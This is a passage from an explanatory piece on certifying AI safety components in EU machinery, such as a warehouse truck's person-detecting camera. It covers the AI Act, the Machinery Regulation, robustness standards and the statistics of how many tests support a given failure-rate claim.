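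The MTC instead recommends restricting or pre-processing the input, with options such as controlled vocabularies. Watts and Cui tried one form of pre-processing, in which an LLM rewrites each command using rules learned from earlier trials. π0's success rate on the human-written phrases rose only from 23% to about 28%.

A controlled vocabulary makes the worst case much easier to test, because with 30 permitted commands a tester can run each one many times. But operators will still type other sentences, which the system has to match to a permitted command or refuse. Li and colleagues found that matching a sentence to the nearest known command failed for a quarter of the restructured sentences in one group of tasks. Refusal also matters more, since every unlisted sentence now counts as invalid, and the MTC's robot safely rejected only 81% of invalid input.

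## Machine-safety certification in the EU: how much testing supports a failure-rate claim

The MTC set its own target of 95% for the inspection robot. A company that sells machinery in the EU has less freedom when the machine's AI protects people, because the product must meet legal requirements and sometimes satisfy an independent certifier. For example, a driverless warehouse truck might have a camera component that stops it when a person is in the way. The law sets no limit on how often the camera may miss somebody, so the manufacturer and the certifier need to agree on a failure rate and on how many tests would support it.

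### What the law requires

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets robustness requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Such a system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Paragraph 4 requires it to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires it to resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. That paragraph also requires measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, but only "where appropriate".

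*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly separates attacks from accidents. It distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns inputs that differ from the original data. A low sun that blinds the truck's camera falls under paragraph 4, and a jacket printed with a pattern that hides its wearer falls under paragraph 5. Neither paragraph sets a numerical requirement, and a single figure could hardly suit uses as different as toys and credit scoring.

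In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable and took machinery out of the direct reach of Article 15. The dates now run as follows:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in products under other EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements still to be added to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

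The last three come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which attributes the delay to late standards and the late setup of national authorities. It also exempts high-risk systems already in use, unless their design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply. BGL's overdraft model could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years, but a major redesign to make it more robust might bring it under the article.

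The general safety law for machines is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. As IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains, a correction moved its start from 14 to 20 January 2027. Until the 2026 change, makers of AI-equipped machines would have had to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules as well. Now the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation itself. (Aviation keeps its own rules too, and its regulator has to take the AI Act's requirements into account.)

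The Machinery Regulation already requires a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check products, to assess some AI. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, this applies to safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The camera on the truck is clearly a safety component, but it is less clear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving. If it does, the truck maker will need a notified body's approval from January 2027, up to 18 months before the AI requirements that the body is meant to check take effect. In the meantime, the maker still has to cover the AI's risks in its general risk assessment, as IBF Solutions notes.

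It is harder to judge whether an inspection camera counts as a safety component. Under the 2026 text, a component counts if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems that serve only "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations" are excluded. Renault's weld check is quality control, but it matters legally because it protects the people in the car, so the exclusion may not cover it.

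### Standards that leave the numbers open

A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared there on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). It governs how a company organises its work and does not cover how often a camera may fail.

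The European standard on robustness is at a much earlier stage. The German standards body, DIN, had listed accuracy and robustness as a single project, *prEN 18229-2*, since May 2025. On 4 August 2026, it registered robustness as a separate project, with the planned number EN 18229-5. The standard on cybersecurity, which matters for adversarial examples, has reached the published draft stage as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). Machine makers also face the problem that the roughly 800 harmonised standards under the old machinery law all need a new listing. Security-Insider expects significant delays and adds that a notified body must approve certain products for which no listed standard exists.

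International standards are further along. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) gives an overview of existing methods, and Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods of the kind described for aircraft. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, and now list the vote on it as closed and the standard as still under development.

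The draft of Part 3 would fix several weaknesses of Renault's protocol. It would require the developer to describe the domain of use and the disturbances expected there, test each part of the domain against its own threshold, and test meaningful combinations of disturbances. Because each part would have its own threshold, a good result in bright light could no longer make up for a bad one in dim light. The draft also treats rare events inside the domain as a robustness issue, which corresponds to the in-distribution worst case.

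The developer chooses the thresholds and only has to justify them. If it sets none at the start, it may derive them during development from a baseline evaluation of the network. A company could therefore measure its camera's performance and make that result the requirement.

A second series, ISO/IEC 22440, covers AI in safety functions. According to DIN, Part 1 also covers the use of conventional technology to keep an AI system safe, and is meant to be used alongside existing functional-safety standards. Part 3, which gives application examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

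### Whether each use needs its own test

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that general standards of this kind are inadequate. A system is robust only in some respect and against something, so the tester has to state which part of its performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances it must withstand ("robustness to what"). For the truck, the first might be the share of people missed, and the second might be low sun, dust and reflective vests.

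They support the argument with two studies of medical image classifiers, which look alike on paper but received entirely different tests:

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue | Chest X-rays |
| Training images from | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test images from | University of Aachen | The same hospital, and a US collection |
| Disturbance | Six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths | A different population of patients |
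| Measurement | AUROC before and after, and how often attacks succeed | AUROC before and after |

Tamponi and colleagues regard attacks as a plausible risk in digital pathology and a change in population as the main risk for the X-rays. A single robustness test for medical images would miss one of these risks.

The two cases support the conclusion less firmly than they appear to. The kidney study also trained on images from one source and tested on images from another, so its data shifted too, but its researchers chose to concentrate on attacks. The tests therefore differ partly because the teams wanted to study different things. Neither test measures how many patients with the disease the classifier would miss at the threshold in use, which is the most obvious question for a hospital.

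The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, by contrast, wants few general requirements, and sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. It also wants the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to a specific use. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They propose general standards for principles and terms, more detailed standards for each domain, and a shared repository where companies can suggest new tests as technology changes.

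Even a standard for warehouse vehicles would not cover a loading gate where the sun shines in at four in the afternoon. The ISO/IEC draft more realistically sets the procedure for choosing a test and leaves the test's content to the developer. This works only if someone competent checks the developer's choices. For safety components, that will often be the notified body.

### TÜV SÜD accepts statistical evidence

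Without a robustness standard, a notified body has to decide what evidence to accept. In October 2026 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company that is a notified body for machinery, announced a partnership with QuantPi, an AI-testing firm that grew out of a German research centre for information security. According to QuantPi's head, TÜV SÜD has formally recognised QuantPi's evidence, so manufacturers can use the results when they apply for approval.

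According to the announcement, QuantPi's platform describes a system's behaviour with statistical guarantees and stated confidence limits, without access to the model's internal values or training data. QuantPi runs the platform under a quality system aligned with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. The partners will start with robots, autonomous vehicles and other machines that move among people. They concede that nobody can fully model or test the places where such machines work, but they say statistics can support reliable conclusions from a limited number of tests.

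The announcement gives no formula, sample size, pass threshold or sampling scheme, so a manufacturer cannot tell from it how many encounters with people the truck must handle safely, or who chooses them. It also names no product that has passed. Without access to the model, a tester cannot run most of AutoAttack and would have trouble judging the truck's resistance to a determined attacker. Without the training data, the tester would have to collect new images to be sure that none of the test images were in the training set.

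The agreement still matters because a certifier has accepted in principle that a confidence limit can count as evidence. The amount of evidence needed for a given limit can be calculated.

### Thirty thousand passes for one in ten thousand

The required failure rate should come from the hazard. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) start with a target for the whole machine, such as being at least as safe as a human or an existing system without AI. They list the hazards systematically and draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that lead to each one. Suppose a truck has a camera that detects people and a bumper switch that stops it on contact, and the switch fails once in 1,000 contacts. If the company tolerates both failing once in 10 million encounters with a person, the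 camera may miss one person in 10,000.

That calculation multiplies the two failure rates, which is valid only if the camera and the switch fail independently. Sunlight doesn't affect a bumper switch, so the assumption is reasonable here, but it would be wrong for a second camera. Suppose two cameras each miss 1% of people, and all the misses happen in low sun, which accounts for 2% of encounters. Each camera then fails in half of the low-sun encounters. Even if the cameras fail independently in low sun, both miss the person in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of encounters. Multiplying the two 1% rates would have given 0.01%. The redundancy that Article 15 recommends therefore helps most when the backup works in a different way.

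Now suppose the camera passes $n$ tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The tester can reject every rate for which a clean record would have had a probability below 5%. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper limit, $p_{\max}$:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

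To support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the camera has to pass about 30,000 tests without a failure. If people get in the truck's way 20 times a day, one truck would take about 1,500 working days to encounter that many cases.

A camera that only just meets the requirement, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of getting through this test's 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 74% chance, the manufacturer needs a camera that fails a tenth as often, at a true rate of 1 in 100,000.

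One failure does not rule out the claim, but it raises the number of tests required:

| Failures found | Tests needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If someone plans 30,000 tests, finds one failure and then continues to 47,000, the camera gets a second chance to pass. A camera whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

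An average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 also provides little information about the rate in rare conditions. If low sun accounts for 2% of encounters, only 600 of 30,000 random tests include it, and if all 600 pass, the tester can only claim a failure rate below 0.5% in low sun. To claim 1 in 10,000 for low sun, the tester needs 30,000 passes in it, which takes about 1.5 million random encounters. A fleet of 100 trucks would need about two years to collect that many.

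The number of defects available for testing limits what a weld-inspection test can show. Catching all 500 defects in Renault's dataset would show only that a component misses fewer than about 0.6% of defects. At the dataset's defect rate, that is up to 1.3 missed defects per 10,000 welds. At the challenge's prices, those misses would cost about 3,900, on top of the 9,700 that an error-free component costs.

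Chen and Zeng had 100 defective welds in their test set, enough to support a failure-rate limit of 3%. The larger Renault dataset has about 1,600 defects, which would support a limit of 0.19% overall, but only 2.2% for each of its 12 types of seam if the defects were spread evenly. The actual limits would be higher, because developers need many of those defects for training. A plant with a dozen photographs of a rare condition, all classified correctly, can claim only that the failure rate is below 22%.

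### Weighting the tests by use

The manufacturer can test low sun deliberately by parking the truck at the gate on sunny afternoons and moving dummies past it. Low sun is then more common in the tests than in normal operation, so the tester has to weight the results by the operational profile.

Dong and colleagues build their method for estimating reliability on this idea. They split the space of possible inputs into many small cells. Each has to be so small that all the inputs in it have the same correct answer, which they ensure by keeping it smaller than the distance between inputs of different classes. They estimate from operating data how likely the next input is to fall into each cell. They then test random variations inside the cells and add up the results:

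$$\lambda=\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i .$$

$\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls into cell $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the share of that cell that the model gets wrong, and $\lambda$ is the probability that it gets the next input wrong. If 40% of inputs fall into cells with an error share of 0.01%, 59% into cells with 0.02% and 1% into cells with 2%, then $\lambda$ is about 0.036%, and more than half of that comes from the 1% of inputs in the last group. The method can yield a confidence limit for $\lambda$ as well as an estimate. Dong and colleagues tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground robot, among other cases.

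They argue that earlier methods each left out half of the formula. Testers who sampled from operating data ignored how the model behaves near each tested input, while robustness researchers ignored how often each input occurs.

Camera images have too many cells for a tester to examine more than a sample. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, and dividing each value's range in two gives $2^{3072}$ cells. Suppose the sample consists of 500 photographs, and the model correctly classifies 10,000 variations of each. Those five million correct answers are not evidence of a failure rate below one in a million, because variations of a photograph provide very little evidence about scenes that nobody photographed. The model could fail on every image in up to 0.6% of the cells that occur in use without any of the 500 photographs falling in those cells.

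With broad conditions instead of tiny cells, the method is much easier to apply. Suppose the truck maker can afford 30,000 tests and can spread them in proportion to use or equally over three conditions. If the camera passes them all, the 95% limits are:

| Condition | Share of use | Tests in proportion to use | Limit | Equal tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 21,000 | 0.014% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
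| Artificial light | 28% | 8,400 | 0.036% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Low sun | 2% | 600 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| All use | 100% | 30,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 0.021% |

The last row for equal tests is calculated as before. A test record with no failures rules out every combination of failure rates that would have made such a record less than 5% likely, and the worst remaining combination has all the failures in daylight. Compared with proportional tests, equal tests double the limit for all use but cut the limit for low sun to about a seventeenth. The equal split is also less sensitive to errors in the profile. If low sun made up 10% of encounters instead of 2%, with daylight reduced to match, the limit from proportional tests would rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, while the limit from equal tests cannot exceed 0.03% for any mix.

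For a safety component I would expect a certifier to prefer the equal split.

### Between the average and the worst case

Inside each cell, Dong and colleagues measure what researchers call probabilistic robustness: the share of random changes to an input that the model handles correctly. In the notation of the first section, with $D(x)$ for a distribution of changes to the image $x$, the corresponding loss is

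$$R_{\text{prob}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\Pr_{x'\sim D(x)}\big(f(x')\neq y\big)\Big].$$

$R_{\text{avg}}$ measures the loss on the unchanged image, $R_{\text{pert}}$ the loss under the most damaging change, and $R_{\text{prob}}$ the share of changes that do damage. If one change in 10,000 makes the camera miss a person, the image counts as a complete failure in $R_{\text{pert}}$ but as a loss of 0.01% in $R_{\text{prob}}$. $R_{\text{prob}}$ cannot exceed $R_{\text{pert}}$ as long as $D(x)$ contains only changes that the attacker could make.

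A model's accuracy can be much higher under random noise than under attack. Random noise did little or no harm to PRBench's ordinary network in 2025 and to the British bolt detector in 2026, but attacks badly damaged the accuracy of both.

Dong and colleagues consider the probabilistic measure more useful in practice. They argue that hardly any model resists every possible change to every input and that every application has some acceptable level of risk, so a certifier wants to know whether the probability of failure is low enough. This argument is persuasive for dust, vibration and sunlight, and it fits paragraph 4 of Article 15 and the kind of evidence that QuantPi offers. It does not work for paragraph 5, because an attacker who has found the one damaging pattern in 10,000 will use it every time.

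$R_{\text{prob}}$ also depends on the perturbation distribution $D(x)$. PRBench used independent noise on every pixel, which is easy to generate but does not resemble a smear on a lens. A probabilistic robustness figure on a certificate is uninformative without its distribution, just as a worst-case score is without its perturbation set.

### When thirty thousand tests are worth less

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the tests are independent, the labels are correct, and the model and the conditions stay the same. In a factory, each of these assumptions can fail badly enough to change the conclusion.

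Camera images are rarely independent. At 25 frames per second, 30,000 frames are 20 minutes of video, and a camera that recognises a person in one frame will probably recognise them in the next. Suppose the frames come from 300 encounters of 100 frames each, and the correlation between frames of one encounter is 0.5. The usual rule for clustered samples makes them equivalent to $30{,}000/(1+99\times0.5)$, or about 600, independent tests, which raises the limit from 0.01% to 0.5%. The tester should count encounters rather than frames, and vary the people, trucks and days.

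A manufacturer can also undermine the result by repeating the test. A camera with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer may run the test up to ten times with new samples and submit the best result, that chance rises to 40%. If it corrects the camera's failures and retests on the same images, a pass means very little, because the images have become part of the development data. A certifier therefore needs to see every attempt, including failed ones.

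Wrong labels can hide real failures as well as create false ones. Suppose operators overlook one weld defect in 20, and the component, which learned from their labels, overlooks the same ones. If the component catches all 500 defects listed in the dataset, the test suggests a miss rate below 0.6%. But the welds contained about 526 defects, and the component missed 26 of them, or 5%. False failures are easier to notice. If 1% of the labels in a 30,000-image test are wrong, a perfect component appears to fail 300 times, which would prompt an investigation. To support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000, the labels have to be more reliable than the component, which may require several independent inspectors or a destructive test of the weld.

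The limit applies only to the version of the model that was tested. The ISO/IEC draft notes that even moving a network to other hardware can change its numerical precision, and recommends checking the effect statistically. If the manufacturer retrains the camera's model every month, it would in principle need 30,000 new labelled encounters each time.

There is a cheaper way to approve small updates. The new version can fail on an input only if the old version also fails there or the two versions disagree. So

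$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+p_{\text{disagree}},$$

and the rate of disagreement can be measured on recordings without labels. If the two versions agree on 30,000 independent recordings, they disagree on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs. Together with the old limit, this gives at most 2 in 10,000 for the new version (with a confidence of at least 90%, because either limit could be wrong). The allowance grows with every update, so after a few of them the manufacturer has to run the full test again. An update that fixes many errors will also fail this check, because it disagrees with the old version on purpose.

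### Audits that do not stop

Conditions can change even if the model stays the same, for example when the warehouse adds a skylight or its staff start wearing new uniforms. The ISO/IEC draft requires the user of a network to collect representative data regularly during operation and apply the original thresholds again, more often where the risk is higher.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a specification for continuous auditing, TS 104 008, which Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes. A company first collects the requirements that laws, standards and customers place on its AI system. It translates them into risks, measurements and thresholds that software can check. Assessments run on a schedule or after a trigger, such as a model update, data drift or unusual performance. Each time, software gathers test results, logs and data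 samples, compares them with the thresholds, and updates a record of whether the system still conforms. The company can review the results itself or give an outside auditor access, and a certification body can base its certificate on current data. Each system also has a named person responsible for reducing its risks.

For the truck, this would replace a certificate that describes the camera as it was on the day of the test. It would not reduce the number of tests needed to notice a problem. Suppose an auditor checks 500 encounters a week, and a new skylight raises the camera's failure rate tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The auditor has a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure in a given week, and it takes six weeks for that chance to reach 95%. In those six weeks, a fleet of 100 trucks has 84,000 encounters and the cameras miss about 84 people. The bumper switches would stop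 the truck in almost all of these cases, but only after it touched the person.

Triggers that need no labels can respond sooner. Software can detect on the first day that the images have become brighter, and the company can slow the trucks until it has tested the camera under the skylight. This works for changes that affect the recorded measurements. Brightness is an obvious thing to record, but the measurements might not reflect a change such as new uniforms.

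The trucks' bumper switches also provide a partial record of camera failures. When a switch stops a truck that the camera had not already stopped, the camera has probably missed something. At 2,000 encounters a day, the fleet reaches 30,000 in about two weeks, far faster than any test programme. However, the switches record only the people a truck touched, not those who saw it coming and stepped aside. The company would therefore still have to review a random sample of recordings to learn how often the camera failed.
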